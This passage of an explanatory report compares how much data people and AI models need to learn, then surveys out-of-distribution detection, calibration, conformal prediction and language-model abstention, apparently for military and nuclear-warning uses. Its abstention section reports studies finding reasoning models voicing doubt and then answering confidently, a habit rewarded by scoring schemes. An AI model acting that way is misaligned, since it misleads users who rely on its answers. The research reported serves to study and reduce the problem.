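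| ARC-AGI-3, September | Raw grid, no rules or goal | Median actions of those who completed the level | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The input determines how much a player has to work out. Botos's models received a list of objects, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player gets 4,096 coloured cells and has to identify which of them form an object. Prior knowledge can also help or harm. Familiar conventions give players a head start in popular games, but in ARC-AGI-3 they led GPT-5.5 to look for Breakout rules that did not apply.

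Scharre's description of AI systems as "terrible at adapting to novelty" still fitted how the leading models played these games in spring 2026. By September it no longer did, at least when a model could act freely, see the effect at once and keep its own reasoning. An intelligence officer facing an unfamiliar adversary can keep their own reasoning, but usually can't act freely or see the effect at once. A machine in the same post would face the same limits.

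## How much data training takes, and whether the comparison with humans is fair

The action count in ARC-AGI-3 starts at zero for each game, so it leaves out what GPT-6 Astra and the human testers had learned beforehand. Astra had learned from an enormous body of text, and the testers had spent decades handling objects and, in many cases, playing games. Including this experience changes the comparison enormously, and whether Astra or the humans come out ahead depends on what one counts.

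Whether the comparison is fair matters most in fields with few records, such as nuclear warning. If people only seem to learn faster because of what they already knew, a system with suitable general training might also need few cases.

### Counting words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone who is awake 15 hours a day takes in about 197 million words in 18 years. He compares this with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and puts the difference at close to a million-fold.

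A million is near the top of that range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and only a training set of 200 trillion would make the ratio a million. Samuel Knoche, whose 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap dissolves on closer inspection, lists totals for openly released models: 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. With 40 trillion, the ratio is 200,000. (Many words take more than one token, so the ratio in words is a little lower.)

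People also differ a good deal from one another. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and that keen readers add about ten million a year. The last column compares his totals with 40 trillion tokens:

| Person | Words so far | How many times more the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 6.7 million |
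| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 670,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 1.3 million |
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 100,000 |

Even a child who hears little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school, as Frank points out.

These totals measure how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs. According to Knoche, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but companies have usually found new text more economical.

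### Counting the senses

A child also sees, hears and touches things. Knoche estimates the visual part in bits. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, a figure measured in guinea pigs. The two eyes see largely the same scene, so he multiplies by 1.2 instead of 2, which gives 12 million bits per second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text token carries about 4 bits, because much of any text is predictable, so 40 trillion tokens carry 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as many bits as the model.

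Dwarkesh Patel also counts sensory input, but in tokens, and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, the model has received 400 times as many tokens as the person. The two estimates differ so much because they use different units. If 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits make 100 billion tokens, each sensory token represents 24,000 bits, while a text token represents four.

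Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, doubts that either count explains much. Commenting on Knoche's essay, he recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. If someone can lose 99% of the data without losing intelligence, the volume of that data can't be what makes people learn efficiently. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, though this point is weaker because signs are language too.

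This reply undermines the 15-to-1 ratio in the child's favour without restoring the 200,000-to-1 ratio in the model's favour. On Byrnes's figure, a blind child would still receive up to 2.4 × 10¹³ bits through the other senses, about a seventh of what the text contains. Knoche guesses that the other senses together might match vision, in which case a blind child would still receive far more than the model. Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness. A blind child learns about objects by handling them and about colours by talking to people who see, and a few well-chosen experiences like these may teach as much as hours of looking at a wall.

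### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, avoids some of these problems by giving models about as much language as a child gets. In the main English tracks, entrants may use at most 10 million or 100 million words. The contest added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in 2026 (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The rules also limit repetition. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains, the total number of words a model reads in training, counting repeats, may not exceed ten times the size limit. Reading a thousand-word article ten times, for example, adds 10,000 words to that total.

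The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared entries across several years. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%.

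That best model dates from 2024, when entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% in May 2026. A limit on repetition introduced since 2024 may explain part of the difference, but the contest was still open, so the top score could still rise.

Models do worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. A small model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and did barely better than chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not improve the result on questions. By the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, children handle grammar much as adults do.

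More training text improves the basic grammar score surprisingly little. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The trillions of extra tokens used to train the larger model seem to improve mostly other things, such as knowledge of the world. EWoK tests such knowledge, and guessing scores 50% on it. The highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word track was 59.54% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) came out.

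Models trained on a child-sized amount of language also lack robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, which makes large models flexible. The organisers wanted to test entries by prompting them, but found that so little data did not produce this ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the mechanism for copying an answer from an earlier example appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child who learns a board game at school has heard perhaps a hundredth of that. This is better evidence of a real gap than the raw totals, because it compares what children and models can do after a similar amount of language.

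Neural networks may not need billions of examples to learn this way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained tiny transformers that acquired a similar mechanism from 640,000 short sequences designed to reward it. Ordinary text may simply be an inefficient way to teach the skill.

Bazin and colleagues found that models don't consistently learn more from conversation with children than from Wikipedia. One type of model scored the same on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after training on 4.3 million words of either. Frank suggested that children may benefit from the way adults talk to them, in simple sentences and about things both can see. The result doesn't rule this out, because the models were trained only on transcripts, whereas a child also sees what the adult is pointing at.

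How encouraging these results are depends on the standard used to judge them. The organisers (Wilcox et al., 2025) conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin's team objects that no model has consistently matched people, and that ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

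### What people bring to a new game

A good prior can make up for a lack of examples. In the puzzle with the blue bars, a solver who already knew that position never matters could have chosen between the two rules without a third example.

In an experiment that Knoche describes, Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such assumptions. They took a simple platform game, in which players climb ladders and avoid dangers, and removed the clues people normally use. In some versions, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks or added blocks as distractions. In others, they hid which surfaces could support the player, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game by 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

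Individual changes slowed people substantially. When the researchers masked the main clues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what worked. The team also tested a reinforcement learning program, which tried actions and adjusted to the rewards. On a smaller version of the game, most of the changes hardly affected it, because it had never used the clues. It slowed down only when things with the same function no longer looked alike.

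In this one game, those visual assumptions were worth a factor of ten or more. That is far less than the ratios in the word counts, but the players kept many other advantages. They still knew how to steer a figure around a screen, and they expected objects to persist and causes to have effects. Experimenters can't remove that knowledge from an adult, so this kind of experiment can't measure how well people learn without any prior knowledge.

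Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did the reverse by giving a program human-like assumptions. Their agent, EMPA, started with the assumption that a game contains objects, physical rules, other agents and goals, and worked out the details by playing. In simple Atari-style games, it learned nearly as efficiently as people. In the discussion under Knoche's essay, Byrnes objected that EMPA is not a deep-learning system, so it provides no evidence about how efficient deep learning is. Another commenter replied that EMPA shows how much of human efficiency comes from prior assumptions rather than from a special way of learning.

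Both have a point. EMPA shows that the right assumptions are enough for fast learning in such games, but its programmers wrote those assumptions by hand, using what they already knew about games. A network would have to learn them from data, and EMPA's results don't show how much data that would take.

Dwarkesh Patel argues against treating evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining, because the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold the equivalent of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, since three billion genetic letters at two bits each come to 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, too many for genes to specify one by one, so most of what a person knows must be learned during their lifetime.

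Genes can still influence what a brain learns from its experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specialised cost functions, which measure error or success and direct learning in different parts of the brain. Hunger, pain and curiosity are familiar built-in signals of this kind. A few such signals take up little space in a genome and could spare a child much useless experience, though how much is unknown.

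### Practising inside a world model

A learner can also get more out of each experience by imagining the results of different actions. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang et al., 2024) presents a program that plays a game and trains a network, called a world model, to predict what each action will lead to and what reward will follow. Before each move, the program uses this model to compare several candidate actions, spending most of its computation on the promising ones. It also reassesses recordings of earlier play with the improved model, so it can learn from a single experience several times.

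Its standard test is a set of 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play in each, or about two hours. The usual score is

(program's points − points from random play) / (human points − points from random play)

so 1 means human level. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. An average above 2 sounds as if the program were comfortably better than people, but a few enormous wins raise it. A program that scored 7 in one game and 0 in six others would average exactly 1. Knoche reports that it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and he gives these examples:

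| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

EfficientZero V2 does best in fast games that reward the player constantly. It fails where rewards are rare and a player has to explore systematically or carry out a long plan. In nine of the 26 games, including Private Eye and Seaquest, the human score is higher than that of every deep-learning program in the comparison. A person can guess that a detective in a game should look for clues, but EfficientZero V2 can't plan toward a reward until it has found one. An earlier program, Agent57, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection by rewarding itself for reaching new situations, though it used far more than two hours of play.

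Byrnes questions whether two hours is the right number. AlphaZero, for example, trained by playing 40 million games of chess or Go against itself. Even if someone proved that it needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million essential to understanding how it learns. People also rehearse, but they do it during waking hours when they could be taking in new experience.

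Byrnes is right to count imagined practice when comparing people with machines. But the two hours is the more useful figure for someone who has few real incidents and plenty of computers. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) took imagined practice furthest. It learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training. A military could in principle train a system on recordings of past exercises in the same way. But a system that practises against a learned model of an adversary also picks up that model's errors, and a model based on peacetime behaviour would prepare the system for an adversary that behaves as it does in peacetime.

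### How much data a bigger model can save

Larger language models need less text to reach a given quality, and the brain is very large, so some researchers expect size to close the gap. Dwarkesh Patel argues that a well-known formula rules this out. Hoffmann et al. (2022) fitted it to the results of training many models, in the work that produced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants.

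The computing needed for training grows with N × D. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The larger size lowers the second term by a% of its value, and the smaller dataset raises the third by b% of its value. At the best division of the budget, the two effects cancel:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The second term therefore equals b/a times the third, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ.

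Now suppose that the model becomes infinitely large, so that the second term disappears. To keep the same loss, the third term can grow until it equals the old total. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this requires,

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann's team found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu et al. (2024) corrected the fit and found a to be about 0.35 and b about 0.37, which gives 2.06^2.70, or about 7. Dwarkesh Patel's figure of roughly 10 is slightly high, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

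The same formula gives the savings from more realistic increases in size. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion connections with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15.

| Increase in model size | Data falls by a factor of (original fit) | Data falls by a factor of (corrected fit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 15 times | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.2 |
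| Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.0 |

So a model the size of the brain would need about a quarter of the data. Even a model of unlimited size would lower a ratio of 200,000 only to about 24,000.

The limit applies to a model that started with the best balance of size and data. Companies often train smaller models on more data than that balance calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. If the second term accounts for three-quarters of such a model's removable loss, unlimited size would eliminate that term and let the third grow fourfold without raising the loss. This would cut the data needed by a factor of 4^(1/0.28), or about 140, with the original exponents, and by about 40 with the corrected ones. Increasing size could therefore save much more data for a small, heavily trained model, such as one that has to fit on a vehicle.

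The formula also describes only one family of networks, trained in one way. It predicts average loss on text, not the ability to handle a new task, and no experiment has tested it at infinite size. A new algorithm could change any of the constants. For example, Yang et al. (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on pairs of related documents in its existing training text, then added the new documents to the training data. According to Knoche, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have given, but it required extra computing.

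We can't use the formula to work out how brains learn either, because a connection between nerve cells is not a weight and brains don't learn by predicting tokens from the web. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern proposes that brains are networks with far more capacity than their data require, and that they learn in large steps from small, varied sets of experience. If he is right, extrapolating from today's training runs would miss this effect entirely. His idea is only a proposal, but it is compatible with Dwarkesh Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve.

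### Learning to drive

Dwarkesh Patel, Byrnes and Knoche agree on many of these facts but draw different conclusions. Patel thinks companies have improved their models mainly with more and better data, and that it is unclear whether the models have become much faster learners. Byrnes expects the brain uses a much better learning algorithm, which nobody has yet found. He has guessed that a human-level system could train on a single gaming graphics card, though he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. Knoche attributes most of the gap to priors, imagined practice and size, and thinks familiar methods can largely close the rest, usually with more computing.

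Driving is a good test because people learn it late and quickly. Dwarkesh Patel gives about 20 hours of practice for a teenager. He adds that even if we count 16 years of earlier physical experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Knoche puts Waymo's driverless cars at about 200 million miles and Tesla's customers at 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, and with 15 waking hours a day, the ratios are:

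| Human experience counted | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of driving practice | 330,000 times | 17 million times |
| 16 years of waking life (about 88,000 hours) | 76 times | 3,800 times |

Dwarkesh Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo's miles on real roads. Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio. But most of Tesla's miles come from customers' everyday driving, and the company did not necessarily need them all for training. The teenager's 20 hours also produce only a beginner, whereas a company needs a driver it can trust in thousands of cars at once.

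As Knoche argues, counting a person's earlier life removes most of the apparent gap. Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, and his own argument takes earlier life into account. He argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If such an algorithm existed, he says, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

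Knoche replies that the computer in the car may be the obstacle. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has about 4,700 times as many connections as that. Both companies already train their systems inside learned world models, so a lack of such training can't explain why the systems need so much data. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

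The scaling formula lends this some support, since making a model larger saves the most data when the original model is small and trained on a huge amount of data. But the formula is based on text, and nobody has established that it applies to driving. Two years of driving would also be about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times what the teenager gets. Byrnes is therefore still right that no existing system has learned to drive the way people do. This does not prove that a new algorithm is needed, because the experiment may have been too expensive to run so far.

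### Expert data for models that are already trained

Humans' priors are a weaker excuse for models' data needs after pretraining, because the model then has more background knowledge than any person. Dwarkesh Patel argues that models still learn new skills slowly. He says that for each skill, even one such as turning old documents into polished Word files, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to produce worked examples, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. Someone with a general education doesn't need that many teachers to learn another programming language. A student might also try a textbook problem only once or twice, whereas a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

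A model can pick up a new notation from one example in its input, but what it learns in context does not last. A lasting skill requires changes to the weights, and learning that way is slower and takes much more data. People can keep what they learned from a few examples, at least roughly, and build on it the next day.

Knoche's explanation for the slow route is that current methods update the model from attempts it has actually made, without a world model in which it could try out alternatives. He expects that adding one would help most where real attempts are expensive and answers are hard to check. But he allows that models might remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, so his claim that most of the gap disappears is weaker here than for the raw totals. Byrnes can explain the same facts by abilities he thinks brains have and language models lack, above all continuous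 learning. The two explanations overlap a good deal and differ mainly on whether the remedy is already in sight.

Dwarkesh Patel's evidence is also limited, because it consists largely of job advertisements and the revenue of companies that sell expert data. These show how much data developers buy, but not how much a model needs to reach a trained person's level. A company that will use a skill in billions of sessions can afford to buy far more examples than the model needs. Professionals have also had years of education and correction. A fair test would teach a model and an experienced professional the same unfamiliar skill, and count how many examples each needed to reach the same error rate and still have it a month later.

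Dwarkesh Patel points out that companies can be extremely wasteful in training and still make money, because one trained model serves everybody. For a buyer, this economic argument works only where there are many experts and many uses. An intelligence service that wants a model for common office work can benefit, since the developers have already paid for the examples. No comparable supply of examples exists for nuclear crises, because very few people have managed one and each of them has seen only one or two.

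## Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

A system built for nuclear crises will face situations for which it has no examples. It could still be useful if it recognised those situations and abstained (declined to answer and passed the case to someone else). A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, doesn't do this by default.

### Why a classifier can be sure about something it has never seen

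Suppose that a program sorts images of aircraft into fighters, airliners and helicopters. The last layer of its network produces one number for each category, called a logit, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for that category. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a category = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all categories

In this invented example, the program sees a fighter and then a balloon, which was not in its training data:

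| | Fighter | Airliner | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the fighter | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Logits for the balloon | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Probabilities for either image | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The balloon provides much weaker evidence for every category, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the output can't indicate that no category fits.

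Developers could add a fourth category, "other", but they would have to supply examples of it, and the most dangerous unfamiliar inputs are the ones nobody thought to include. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines this remedy among several others and concludes that none solves the underlying problem. A program trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

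### Four kinds of detector

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how strange it seems and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest detector flags an input if its highest class probability is low. It would not flag the balloon, whose highest class probability was 99.1%. It would flag a distant aircraft that could be either a fighter or an airliner, even though the training data may contain thousands of such images. Li's team points out that uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label applies.

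A second detector uses the logits before softmax discards their overall size. It computes an energy:

E = −ln(sum of e^(logit) over all categories)

The energy is −9.01 for the fighter and −4.01 for the balloon, so a threshold of −6 would separate them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave one of those photographs a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score accepted 33% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 51% for the highest probability. However, ordinary training does not force the logits to be low for an unfamiliar input, and the energy score still accepted 53% of pictures of textures.

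Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data, using the network's features, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. The Mahalanobis method calculates the centre and spread of each category's features, then finds how far a new input is from the nearest centre, relative to that spread. A distance of four units is large if a category's examples usually lie within one unit of the centre, but not if they usually lie within five. A related method measures the distance to the closest training examples instead.

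Distance-based detection fails when the network has not learned the features that would separate the new input from the old ones. Li's team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. The team also trained a separate program on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even this program could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others. Developers can therefore tune such a detector well only if they already know what it will have to detect.

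The last approach trains several models from different random starting points and checks whether they disagree. Suppose that two models each give an ambiguous aircraft a 50% chance of being a fighter and a 50% chance of being an airliner. For a balloon, one says "fighter" with 99% confidence and the other says "airliner" with 99% confidence. The averages are the same, but the disagreement is not:

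disagreement = uncertainty of the average − average uncertainty of the models

The disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the aircraft and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the balloon. The method works only if the models make different errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained on the same data often share errors, and if both models call the balloon a fighter, the disagreement is zero. Li's team lists this approach among the remedies that do not solve the problem.

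### How well detectors work

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. These are AUROC results for a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. "Near" images are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and "far" images are easier:

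| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 71.1% | 90.2% |

No method was best on every dataset. Zhang's team sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far groups by how hard they were for detectors, which partly explains the gap between the groups. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) labels two collections "near" that Zhang's team labels "far".

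Newer detectors use models such as CLIP to compare an image with written descriptions of things outside the category list. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that one such method reached an AUROC of 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO, one of the near collections. Its FPR@95 on NINCO was 60.9%, so it accepted about six in ten unfamiliar images as familiar. CLIP was probably trained on web images of similar objects, which makes this test easier than one with a truly new kind of object.

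A detector with an AUROC of 84% can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If ten of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector performs as it did on NINCO, it catches about four of the ten and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 familiar ones. Only 7% of its alarms are then correct, and analysts would soon be tempted to ignore them.

A detector should also let through familiar things seen under changed conditions, if the classifier can still handle them. Zhang's team added blurred, redrawn and newly collected images to the test's familiar inputs, which made the test much harder for all current methods.

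### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether better methods could remove these failures in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given only familiar examples but enough of them, can come arbitrarily close to the best rule its type of model can express. It must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, whatever share of the inputs is unfamiliar.

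If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, detection is not learnable for any type of model that has a real choice between accepting and flagging, because the same input can come from either source. Suppose a radar signal makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of all inputs are unfamiliar, familiar cases of the signal make up 18% of all inputs and unfamiliar cases make up 5%, so a detector should accept it. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the shares are 10% familiar and 25% unfamiliar, so the detector should flag it. The training data are identical in both situations, so no procedure can learn from them which rule to use.

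Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is unlearnable when the model has limited capacity in a technical sense, its rules can accept infinitely many inputs, and, for any given input, some rule available to it could flag that input. Roughly speaking, a finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them. Without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that this offers little reassurance.

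The researchers also have a positive result for developers who work with a fixed number of familiar datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single rule can perform close to the best possible on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data at once. According to the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), this supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition and turns several of the negative results into positive ones, but detection is still not always learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap.

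These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a detector can still work well on a particular kind of unfamiliar input, such as commercial drones for an air-defence system built before such drones were common. The detector's developers have to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, and an adversary has an incentive to violate that assumption.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

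Developers can try to make a system's stated confidence trustworthy, rather than flag strange inputs. A system is calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels.

A common way to calibrate a network is to divide all its logits by a constant, called the temperature, which developers choose using familiar examples held out from training. If the aircraft program is overconfident, developers might choose a temperature of 2, which changes the fighter's logits from 9, 4 and 3 to 4.5, 2 and 1.5 and lowers its top probability from 99.1% to 88%. The balloon's top probability also falls to 88%, because the differences between its logits are the same. Calibration makes confidence correct on average for the mixture of inputs used to choose the temperature. If that mixture changes, the program may be right much less than 88% of the time when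 it reports 88% confidence.

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. The program returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 99 held-out examples, it works as follows:

1. For each example, calculate a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
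3. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the correct answer. This is true however poor the model is, although a poor model will return large sets.

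After a shift, the new case may usually rank near the top, so the argument no longer applies. An input from a new category, such as a balloon, is a worse problem because the correct answer isn't on the list, so no set can contain it. If 20% of inputs belong to new categories and the guarantee holds at exactly 90% for the rest, the sets contain the right answer only 72% of the time. Developers can correct for some shifts by reweighting the held-out examples, but this has the same limits as reweighting training examples.

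The same ranking can limit a detector's false alarms on familiar inputs to, say, 5%. It can't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, because nobody has a sample of them to rank. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) also applies conformal methods to the detectors' test scores, to allow for the limited number of test images. Most scores fall by about one point, which is small compared with the gap between scores for near and far images.

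### Language models and questions they should not answer

A language model isn't restricted to a list of categories and can write "I don't know", but it may not do so when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some lacked necessary information, such as a question about a dog's dose of medicine that gave the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rested on a false premise, had no known answer, or concerned events after the model's training.

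The models almost always declined to answer one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never declined on a medical set with missing information. Size made hardly any difference among Meta's Llama models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. On questions about recent events, models that answered more accurately tended to be worse at declining when they should.

After reasoning training, two models abstained less on unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were built from, with an average drop of 24%. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate still, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The researchers used a small language model to decide whether each response counted as abstaining. It agreed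 with human judgement 88% of the time, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. The cause may therefore lie less in reasoning itself than in how developers reward it. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with any chance of success then pays better than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs c points, and p is the chance of being right, guessing pays only when

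p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites theoretical work arguing that models guess because they are rewarded for it, and trains a model with rewards for abstaining and for explaining what information is missing.

Later tests mostly support AbstentionBench's findings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found the same effects of reasoning training and model size on questions that combine text and images. In September 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reported that reasoning models still tended to abstain less well than ordinary versions. They detected early that information was missing, yet wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about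 answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

Commercial models may be better than these results suggest. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed systems, although the main benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date, so its figures should not be applied to GPT-6 Astra. An agency can also easily try adding an instruction that describes when to abstain, which improved the results without making the models refuse many more questions they should have answered.

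Low confidence is an unreliable sign that a question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that detecting wrong answers and detecting unanswerable questions require different signals. If an officer asks when an adversary withdrew its third brigade, and no brigade has withdrawn, a model might confidently give a date that appears in the reports for some other reason. Unanswerable questions also differ from unfamiliar ones. An unanswerable question can be an ordinary one with a number missing, whereas a new kind of attack may leave every number in place. Good results on abstention tests are therefore only indirect evidence that a model would notice such an attack.

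### Novelty without warning in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

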